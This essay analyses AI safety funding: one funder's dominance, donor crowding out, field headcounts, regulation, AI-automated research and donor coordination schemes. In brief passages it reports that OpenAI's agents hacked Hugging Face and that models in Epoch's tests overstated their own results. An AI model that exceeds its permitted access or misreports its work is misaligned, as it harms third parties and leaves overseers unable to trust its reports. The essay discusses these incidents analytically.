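Most of the money in AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and that the next largest funder gave $60 million. These are best guesses with some double counting, but they put Coefficient's share at around 70%.

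Evidence on how other donors react to such a funder consists mostly of statements by fundraisers and donors. In a comment on *Despite billions of extra funding*, someone who runs a small organisation said that because effective altruism had a reputation for having plenty of money, prospective donors assumed everything in the movement had enough. The commenter said this made fundraising harder for small organisations, which needed new donors, but did not affect those that Open Philanthropy already funded in full.

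If this account is accurate, the donors applied the deference argument to their giving. They withdrew because they expected a large funder to pay, and in these cases it did not. The organisation lost gifts without receiving a grant, which is worse than the complete crowding out in Warr's model, where total funding stays the same.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes how new funding can attract other funding instead of displacing it. It explains that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. An organisation that wants no more than half its money from Good Ventures has to raise $1 elsewhere for each $1 it accepts from them, so an outside dollar attracts about one more.

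When c is −1 in the formula, an outside dollar is worth 2m − v, where v is what Good Ventures' dollar would have achieved otherwise. If the organisation is no better than Good Ventures' next best option, v equals m and the extra dollar from Good Ventures adds nothing overall. If the organisation is twice as good, the outside dollar does three times as much good as a dollar spent on that next best option.

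Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. This is Coefficient's own judgement, and it is trying to recruit donors, but it also gives specific reasons. Good Ventures declines to fund some work, so gifts to groups it won't fund can't displace its money. Some groups are also more effective with other backers. A conservative policy group, for example, benefits from having recognisably conservative donors.

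The best direct evidence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. It recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder of its main round. According to Manifund, Moskovitz's share of the recommended grants was $29 million and Tallinn's was $34 million, so Tallinn's giving did not visibly fall when a much richer donor arrived. But this is one case, and Tallinn might have given more if Moskovitz had stayed out. Moskovitz might also have given his money through Good Ventures otherwise.

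The wider figures are also hard to reconcile with strong crowding out. Manifund expects Coefficient's AI safety giving to reach $1 billion in 2026. It expects the other funders it lists to give about $850 million in total, up from roughly $160 million in 2025. This comparison exaggerates their growth, because the 2025 list lacks a figure for at least one funder active then, and the 2026 amounts are partly plans. Rapid progress in AI may also have increased giving by both Coefficient and the other funders, since it has made some donors rich and worried many others. Berger reports in his annual letter for Coefficient that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes. The letter doesn't show what those donors would have given without Coefficient.

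Donors who stay may change what they fund. In *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025), a donor who had given away $360,000 of their own money describes giving up on donating on behalf of the whole AI safety community. They control only a tiny share of its money, so they now back projects they personally find unusually promising. Zvi (2025) advises something similar in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reasoning that the best widely known projects have probably found funding, and that the well-known ones still needing money may include many that others examined and rejected. A donor who knows about good work that large funders haven't noticed avoids both problems.

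These donors have moved from projects the large funder can easily see to ones it would probably miss. In effect, they treat c as close to one for prominent organisations and close to zero for obscure ones. This is sensible, though they may overestimate how thoroughly a funder with limited staff has covered the prominent organisations.

### A billion dollars for bednets and vaccines

In global health, for example, other donors recently had advance notice of a large gift. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would give $1 billion that year through GiveWell, up from an earlier commitment of $175 million. It acknowledged that GiveWell's marginal grants would do less good per dollar as a result. It said it was "perfectly rational" for other donors to move some of their giving elsewhere, but warned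 them against moving too much.

A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* suggested that the gift covered most or all of GiveWell's planned grants for 2026, so other donors could support something else and return the next year. Another replied that this assumed GiveWell would grant a fixed amount however much it received. If the amount is fixed, a further gift adds nothing that year and c is one. If GiveWell can expand, c may be small, and a donor loses only the difference in value between GiveWell's old marginal grants and its new ones. GiveWell had lowered its threshold for grants that year from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, a difference of about a quarter.

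Coefficient also expected much more funding for global health in later years, from Good Ventures and from other donors, so it spent more in 2026. It reasoned that money would do more good before that funding arrived, and that charities needed time to grow before they could use larger sums. Expecting others to act later can therefore increase what someone does now, as Ord argued for the growth of research fields. The plan fails if the later donors take the billion as a sign that global health no longer needs them.

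### Displaced people and displaced ideas

Money can reach a field without adding much work if the people are already busy. In 2026 a Coefficient grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the team had shifted towards finding people to fill critical gaps, because good applications for that work weren't arriving. Finding people takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so the team closed an open call for proposals to make room, though the grantmaker would have preferred to do both. More of one kind of grantmaking displaced another, even though the organisation had plenty of money.

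New funders can also displace the work of existing ones. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the field would be better off with several large funders. He concedes that experienced grantmakers are rare and that new foundations may hire them from the old ones. Lewars runs a business that advises donors and says this gives him a conflict of interest.

He also describes a harm of having one dominant funder that funding totals don't capture. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If they drop plans that they expect it to dislike, its money has displaced ideas as well as other donors. One sceptical grantmaker could discourage work on a topic like gradual disempowerment this way without rejecting a single application. However, Lewars's evidence is his own experience, and organisations would also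 try to please their funders if there were several.

The available figures show where researchers end up, but not where they would have gone otherwise. Coefficient cites a figure from MATS, a training programme it supports, that 80% of alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some may have come from outside the field, while others would have joined a safety team anyway. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed out would help show how many people the programme added. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second went into safety work, the programme would have added 20 people per hundred places, rather than the 80 that the headline figure suggests.

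The same question applies to anyone the researcher recruits. Suppose she persuades four people to work on gradual disempowerment while the field is still small enough that each adds about 5,000. If all four come from takeover research, safety loses 500 for each of them, so the net gain is 18,000. If they are economists who would otherwise have studied house prices, safety loses nothing and the gain is close to 20,000. The difference is small because, under the invented figures, an extra person adds much more to gradual disempowerment than to takeover research. If the field had 200 people, an extra person would add 500, so the four takeover researchers would add nothing by moving, while the four economists would add 2,000.

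## Whether the expected effort has reached AI safety

The researcher's choice depends on a forecast of how many people will work on gradual disempowerment. People made similar forecasts about AI safety as a whole, and enough time has passed to check some of them. Since then, public concern, money and staff, research on particular risks, and binding rules have grown at very different rates. The deference argument holds only if somebody reduces the risk in question, so public concern and a large total budget support it only if they lead to work on that risk or to rules that limit it.

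### From fewer than 100 people to about 1,100

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe (Leech 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*). In 2019, it estimated that less than $50 million a year was spent on AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote an essay in 2023 for readers who assumed, as he once had, that plenty of people were already handling AI alignment. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with at least 100,000 machine learning researchers. About seven people at OpenAI were working on how to align systems too capable for humans to supervise, which he considered the core of the problem. Yet he expected society to respond as it had to COVID-19 in March 2020, late and clumsily but with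 great force. He still called for billion-dollar projects and didn't treat the expected response as a reason to stay out of the field.

An analyst counted about 400 full-time AI safety workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy. The analyst used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety.

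Counting researchers by employer produces both undercounts and overcounts. It misses academics who study safety without using the label. A member of one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. An employee of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to AI safety.

The errors are larger for AI companies. The same count lists 15 technical safety researchers and 10 governance staff at OpenAI, while other reports put its safety staff at roughly 200. The higher figure probably includes people who test products or deal with abusive users. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. It put safety staff at about 3.4% of employees at the companies it covered, but did not define a safety role. Arb Research's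 *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams below 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and below 1% at one of them.

Even allowing for these errors, someone who stayed out of AI safety in 2017 because they expected the field to grow was right about the growth. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person in a field of 1,100 adds about an eleventh of what they would have added in a field of 100.

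### Money has grown faster than staff

The funders on Manifund's list gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These rough totals come from public grant databases, job adverts and private communications. They exclude most government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the largest funder's own figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping them enter the field). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed about as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025. But a commitment can fund several years of work. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is due to receive more than $70 million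 over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. Much of the money committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in later years.

Some announced money seems never to arrive. According to Manifund, the Navigation Fund once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised and the claim no longer appears on the fund's website. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Manifund expects $250 million from it in 2026, but by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

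Much larger sums may follow. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher.

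Such a crash would hit donations from AI company staff and from the OpenAI Foundation together, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A donor who expects a dozen funders to cover a gap may really be making one bet on AI share prices. (Another respondent thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.)

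Staff numbers have grown far more slowly than funding. The number of technical researchers doubled in three years, or about 26% a year, while the money on Manifund's list is set to more than triple in one. If returns to each are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 does about 31% as much good as it did in 2025, and an extra technical researcher does about 79% as much. Coefficient reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The recent growth therefore gives donors much more reason than researchers to consider other fields.

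### What counts as safety work

Leech argued that the early headcounts were too low because they ignored academics whose ordinary research also helps with safety. A method for stopping noise from confusing an image classifier makes the product better and may also make a future system safer. He started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied it by the share of their work that is relevant:

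relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into capabilities, and S is the share that goes into the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps make current systems safer. SL is the fraction of work on current safety that carries over to far more advanced AI. Leech then assumed that this work achieves 80% less per unit than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

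Nobody knows these values, so the figures below are invented. If there are 90,000 academics, with C at 80%, CS at 5% and S at 2%, then the work of 5,400 of them helps with current safety. The rest of the estimate depends on SL.

| Current safety work that carries over (SL) | Academics doing relevant work | Equivalent in direct safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 11 |
| 10% | 540 | 108 |
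| 50% | 2,700 | 540 |

A review of safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. Depending on the value of SL, academics contributed a tenth as much as this group, about as much, or five times as much. Leech concluded that academics contributed at least the same order of magnitude as this group, though he had little confidence in his particular estimates.

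One reader thought the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them, and guessed that such people had done about 70% of the valuable work. If so, the academics were worth about 47 direct researchers, and the discount in the middle row would have to be 91% instead of 80%. The reader also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then named two more significant ones that safety researchers had produced in a single year. Another reader compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because thousands of zoologists study animals.

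The comparison with zoology seems right for choosing a career, because how much an extra person can add depends mostly on how many others are attempting the same job. Indirect work still matters, but it belongs under tractability, where 80,000 Hours puts it. The problem of deciding whose work to count also comes up with gradual disempowerment. Many economists study how automation affects wages, and a researcher could count all of them or almost none, depending on how much of their work would help show whether people are losing influence.

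Leech also expected academics to take up safety in growing numbers as AI improved, perhaps until they dwarfed the original field, which would make safety less neglected. He added that this would happen only if people, himself included, didn't discourage investment by declaring victory early. He didn't think his estimate changed the priority of the work.

### Crowded topics and sparse ones

Growth in the total does not show which topics grew. Two 2025 surveys show that people are spread unevenly across topics. One, by Arb Research, estimated the size of some technical topics after about two hours' work on each. The other, the analyst's count, sorted whole organisations by their main subject.

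| Topic | Full-time workers in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs | More than 500 | Arb Research's estimate |
| Interpretability | 122 | Staff of ten organisations and teams |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 10–50 | Arb Research's estimate |
| Lock-in (bad arrangements becoming permanent) | 2 | Staff of one organisation |

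The first row again shows that the estimated size of the field depends on how it is defined. Most of those 500 people work in the companies' training teams, which the analyst's count largely excludes. Including them would nearly double the size of the technical field. They also do the work that companies have the most reason to pay for.

Attention is uneven among the less commercial problems too. The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. The review also lists 34 papers on testing models' general capabilities and six on testing whether models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. These counts are crude measures of effort, since one paper may take a week and another a year.

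Neither survey measures work on gradual disempowerment well. Arb Research excluded policy and indirect risks, which would include much of this work, and warns that its survey mostly captures problems that people can already write papers about. The best available figure is still the guess from early 2025 that fewer than ten economists were taking the risk seriously.

There are signs that effort is reaching related topics. According to Manifund, a German fund that has committed €50 million over three to seven years lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour among half a dozen other interests. The OpenAI Foundation is planning a separate programme on AI's economic effects. Anthropic has studied disempowerment in conversations with its model Claude. It built classifiers that rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three dimensions, and checked them against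 human judgements. A conversation in which someone asks whether to send a message is rated differently from one in which they hand over all their decisions.

Anthropic's study is useful, but it examines people one at a time, using data the company already holds. A population could score well on the study's measures while its government stopped responding to voters. People interested in gradual disempowerment still describe measurable indicators of it as valuable and neglected, so the work the researcher has been considering still appears to need doing.

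Ord's rule gives a rough check on whether too few people work on gradual disempowerment. If there is an 80% chance that later work will make today's work redundant, gradual disempowerment should have a fifth as many people as takeover, or 120 if all 600 technical researchers work on takeover. If it has only 50, an extra person there would be worth 2.4 times as much as one on takeover. But if only 300 of the 600 work on takeover, the target falls to 60 and the extra person would be worth only 1.2 times as much. The case for working on gradual disempowerment therefore depends on counts that nobody has made carefully.

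### Concern has outrun binding rules

Deference may go wrong in other ways, but the public has noticed AI risk in general and is worried about it. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

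In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The 2025 count found about as many people working full-time on safety, though signing a letter takes far less effort.

Their employers followed in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require the leading companies to assess risks and admit outside evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the September call, while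 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different scheme at the end of November. Companies would agree on successive limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offered to collaborate, and argued that it was easy to game.

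Each company loses ground if it slows down alone, so it asks for a rule that binds its rivals too, much as Bob and Sally might ask for a tax to pay for the radio station. This fits Krueger's claim that foreseeing a social dilemma isn't enough to escape it. The companies are also seeking the usual solution, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of his argument, though they haven't yet agreed on what to measure.

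Congress has not supplied the rule either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

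Some binding action exists. Founders Pledge (2026) describes the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement power over the most advanced models, starting in August 2026. In June, President Trump ordered the government to test such models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. The American and British institutes that test models for other dangers rely on companies' cooperation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a US body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October, where it commissioned a report on AI risk and asked for an incident reporting system.

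Founders Pledge concludes that governments will have to respond to sufficiently capable models "whatever the politics", and that the only doubt is whether their response will be adequate. Barnett made the same forecast three years earlier, and the record largely supports it. But the deference argument requires the response to be both in time (part of step 3) and adequate (step 4). If AI systems' abilities keep doubling every few months, a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes will apply to systems very different from the ones its drafters had in mind.

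The response also covers only part of the concern. Governments have moved first on hacking and other dangerous abilities that they can test for in a model before release, but no such test would detect voters losing influence over ten years. Slower development would help with gradual disempowerment by giving people longer to notice it, but none of these measures is aimed at it directly. The researcher can reasonably expect others to act on takeover risk, perhaps inadequately. She has much less reason, from the same evidence, to expect them to act on gradual disempowerment, which is the risk she was planning to leave to them.

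### How much of this would have happened anyway

Much of this effort came from people who did not wait for others to act. More than half of the money expected in 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both already active in 2019. Funding has grown mainly because early donors are giving far more, and only secondarily because new donors have arrived.

These donors also paid for capacity that others later used. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. Stan points out that Coefficient funds Redwood. If everyone in AI safety had waited for a serious incident before paying anyone to study misbehaving agents, OpenAI would have had fewer experienced people to call.

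*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described a surge of safety spending before the November elections. Leading the Future, an opposing campaign group that could spend unlimited sums on elections, had started first, launching in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. By October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, it had gone a quarter without reporting a new donation, and groups favouring safety had become a major source of campaign money. Hashim and Irwin also stress that voters wanted regulation, and donors to safety groups can't take all the credit for that.

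Other parts of the response seem to have depended much less on early safety workers. The June order concerned hacking, which any government would care about. The 1,100 employees see the strongest models every day. Even the head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving attributes her team's urgency largely to rapid progress in AI, the companies' fast-growing revenue and her own daily use of the models. Progress in AI probably determined when people became alarmed, and earlier work shaped the proposals they had ready.

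Suppose half of today's 1,100 safety workers joined only because an earlier community recruited, trained or funded them. Someone who in 2017 expected 1,100 people to join regardless should have expected 550, which doubles the value of her own work under logarithmic returns. If nine-tenths depended on that community, the value rises tenfold. The exact split still matters less to one person's decision than one might expect, because her own absence would have removed only her share of the recruiting. It matters most to somebody who can influence the whole community, such as a large funder or the writer of a popular essay in favour of deference, because their choice could remove a large part of the response that the argument relies on.

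### Leaving the research to AI

Davidson and Shah both count on help from future AI, and that help is arriving quickly for some kinds of work. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, they will complete tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) in around nine months, and a year of it (about 2,000 hours) in under two years.

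A person or a program can check the answers to these tasks, which makes a 50% success rate far more useful than it sounds. If five independent attempts each have an even chance of success, at least one succeeds 97% of the time, and checking the answers shows which. Without a check, nobody could tell which of the five answers to trust.

Epoch AI's tests involve work that is harder to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The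 agents did all the engineering, but the people who had posed the questions rejected both results.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports a further test of six recent models, using tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to judge the quality of safety research.

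The results from METR and Epoch are compatible. AI can already take over much of the coding and experimentation in safety research, and a person who spends 2027 on a large but checkable experiment may find that a model could have done it in 2028 for very little money. People are still needed to choose the questions and judge answers that nobody can check. But at the current pace of progress, a weakness found in models in November 2026 is poor evidence about what they will be able to do in 2028, and the assumption that they will never do this work is at least as bold as Davidson's forecast.

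Good automated researchers would also need computing power, and AI companies decide who gets it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Under the baseline assumptions, the company should move computing power from customers to safety research early in the period of rapid progress. This cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Under the rules Gan tested, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities.

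The percentages come from assumed inputs and aren't a forecast, but the model points to a job that people can't leave to later AI. Someone has to secure a commitment of computing power for automated safety researchers before they exist, when capabilities teams and customers are competing for it. Without rules or public pressure, an AI company may have excellent automated safety researchers but hardly run them.

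For the researcher, this divides the work of measuring human influence into parts. A model could soon collect the data from a hundred countries, clean it and test a thousand versions of an index, so she would gain little by spending two years on that herself. She has more reason to work on deciding what should count as influence, because there is no correct answer to check against and it would be easy to produce an index that makes the companies or governments that paid for it look good. She also needs records of how legislatures and firms make decisions while people still make most of them, because no later system, however capable, can collect a baseline that nobody kept.

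## How funders and organisations can fill the gaps

Suppose a foundation wants someone to start recording how legislatures and companies make decisions, while people still make most of those decisions. The work needs $3 million and a team of three. If nobody is doing it, the right remedy depends on why. A prize won't help if two foundations are each waiting for the other to pay, and a deal between foundations won't help if no qualified person wants the job.

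| What is holding the work up | What can help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Funders each expect another to pay | A fixed share for each, or an agreed funder of last resort | Gaps stay partly open, or other donors leave |
| The project is useless until enough people join | Pledges that bind only if the total is reached | Time lost on campaigns that fail |
| Researchers each expect another to start | A named person, or a public register | Others stay away even if the named person stalls |
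| Few people have the skills or the wish to do it | Calls for proposals, prizes, secure salaries | A lot of money, and weeks spent on applications |
| People looked into it and turned it down | Asking them why | An occasional good idea goes unfunded |

### Dividing the bill

Two donors, Alice and Bob, would each pay to close a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to pay, she can spend her money on something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) recommends that they tell each other the truth and pay half each. A reader replied that if they trust each other's judgement, one should close the gap and the other should fund the next best thing they can find together. This plan suits donors with the same values, but if they would spend the savings on different things, paying half each is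 more suitable.

The problem had come up that year with SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. A donor privately told GiveWell they would give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought the charity should raise at most $6.3 million, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had used the information to recommend $1 million less to everyone else, SCI would have raised $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the others had given, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two totals, so that donors would still have a reason to be honest with it.

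A year later GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures, which could have given its top charities anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for a large funder who can't negotiate with thousands of small ones. With an invented gap of 100, they work like this:

| Large funder's rule | Total if others give 40 | Total if others give 41 | What the extra unit adds |
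|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill whatever is left | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Match what others give | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Pay a fixed half of the gap | 90 | 91 | 1 |

If a large funder fills whatever gap is left, the gap closes, but other donors have a reason to stop giving. Matching encourages them to give, but it lets them decide how much the large funder gives and to whom. GiveWell chose a fixed share, with an exception for the most important gaps: Good Ventures would cover either half of a long list of good opportunities (about $44.4 million) or all of the gaps GiveWell considered too important to leave open ($24.9 million), whichever was more. GiveWell thought an even split between one very large donor and everyone else was reasonable, but it mainly wanted a figure that didn't depend on its forecast of what individuals would give. A share based on that forecast would have amounted to filling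 whatever was left.

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objected that Good Ventures was so much richer than the other donors that its fair share was probably above 80%. He also asked why Good Ventures should guard against other donors withdrawing when they hadn't started to. GiveWell answered that individual giving could grow a great deal if there was something left for individuals to fund.

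Another objection, from Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), is that a fixed share protects small donors only if each year's gap is separate. If a charity's unfilled gap carries over in full, an extra dollar from Alice this year makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so the large funder gives 50 cents less. That leaves the following year's gap 50 cents smaller, so the funder gives 25 cents less, and so on until its cuts add up to almost the whole dollar. The rule therefore works best for projects that can only be funded this year.

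Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016 and now decides how much to give these charities based on its own budget and priorities. A fixed half would work badly in AI safety because one funder supplies around 70% of the money. If that funder paid for only half of every project, then out of every $100 available, the other donors' $30 could complete $60 worth of projects, and $40 of the large funder's money would be left unspent. A few large funders can also talk to one another, which GiveWell says often produces a fair split.

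Capping one funder's share can still make sense for an organisation that needs to be independent. GiveWell (2017) limits support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses. It can do this because it has many other donors, but a new institute for studying gradual disempowerment would not have them.

### Agreeing who pays last

Funders can also agree that one of them will pay if nobody else has by a certain date. This amounts to filling whatever gap is left, so it discourages other donors for the same reason. But GiveWell notes that other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other likely supporters, which may well be true of records of legislative decisions.

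Suppose the records are worth $10 million, and there is a 60% chance that other donors will pay the $3 million if nobody promises to. If the foundation promises to pay, the others leave it to do so, and the chance of getting the records rises from 60% to 100%, a gain worth $4 million. The foundation spends $3 million, so the promise is worthwhile even if the others waste the $1.8 million they save on average. If the others had been 80% likely to pay, the gain would be only $2 million, and the promise would be worthwhile only if they spent their savings well. So a funder of last resort should choose projects that others are unlikely to fund and name them in advance, because if it promised to rescue any good project, other donors would wait for it to fund all of them.

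The promise also makes organisations depend on the funder, and ending that dependence is expensive. When GiveWell planned Good Ventures' budget, it set aside money for "exit grants", which give an organisation time to adjust after its funder leaves.

### Pledges that depend on a total

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a village dyke, which won't stop a flood if it is only half built, to separate two reasons why people don't contribute. A villager may stay at home because he expects too few others to come, so that his work would be wasted, or because he expects enough others to come without him. The mayor can address the fear of wasted work by announcing that building will start only if enough people sign up. This is an assurance contract, and crowdfunding sites do the same when they refund everyone if a campaign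 misses its target.

The villager can still hope that others will sign in his place. The mayor can remove that hope by making everyone's signature necessary, but then the village floods if even one person refuses. If signing takes a little trouble, a villager who expects someone else to refuse won't sign either, and his own refusal is enough to cause the flood.

Bagnoli and Lipman predicted in 1989 that a refund would lead a group to fund a worthwhile project, and Bagnoli and McKee confirmed this in a laboratory two years later, as List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) recount in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*. Other laboratory experiments also found that people gave more when they could get their money back, especially if the target was high.

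List and Lucking-Reiley then tried it on real donors. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a new university centre for environmental policy that wanted computers costing $3,000 each. They divided the households into six groups of 500, asked each group to pay for a different computer, and varied how much of the money the centre already had.

| Already raised | Amount requested | Gifts without a refund offer | Gifts with a refund offer |
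|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The refund offer raised gifts by about a fifth but didn't attract more donors. Money already in hand had a much larger effect. Increasing it from 10% to 67% of the cost more than doubled the number of donors and raised the average gift from about $15 to $40. A foundation that wants others to help pay for the records may therefore do better to pay the first $2 million publicly than to promise the last $1 million. However, the households were giving about $30 each, and a foundation's board will look harder at the project itself than they did.

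Targets don't always help. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) had people play a public goods game only once, with no chance to learn. Groups often failed to coordinate, and the targets the experimenters imposed made no difference at best and often did harm. This held for a range of targets and refund rates.

Tabarrok's own remedy is a dominant assurance contract, which pays the people who signed if the project fails. In his example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), each person would pay $80 for something worth $100 to them. Suppose that ten people have to sign, and that if anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to each person who did sign. Someone who expects a refusal gains $5 by signing. Someone who expects the other nine to sign gains $20 by signing, because the project can't go ahead without her. Signing is better for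 her whatever she expects the others to do, which is the reverse of Bob's position with the radio station. If everyone sees this, everyone signs and the organiser never pays the $5.

This works because the organiser knows that all ten people value the project at more than $80. Tabarrok also considers the case where valuations are private. If each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, a profit-maximising organiser asks about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time, even for a project that costs nothing to produce. The forum post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people known to value the good above some minimum.

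Funders and organisations can improve on an ordinary refund by adding a bonus for contributors if the campaign fails. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 units for a project that was always worth at least 469 to the group. They funded 43.5% of projects with a plain refund, 60.5% when the refund came with a bonus of 20% of each person's pledge, and 67% when only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus. The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the organiser less. It also discouraged waiting, whereas students who could earn the bonus at any time often held back until the final seconds, and some campaigns then narrowly failed.

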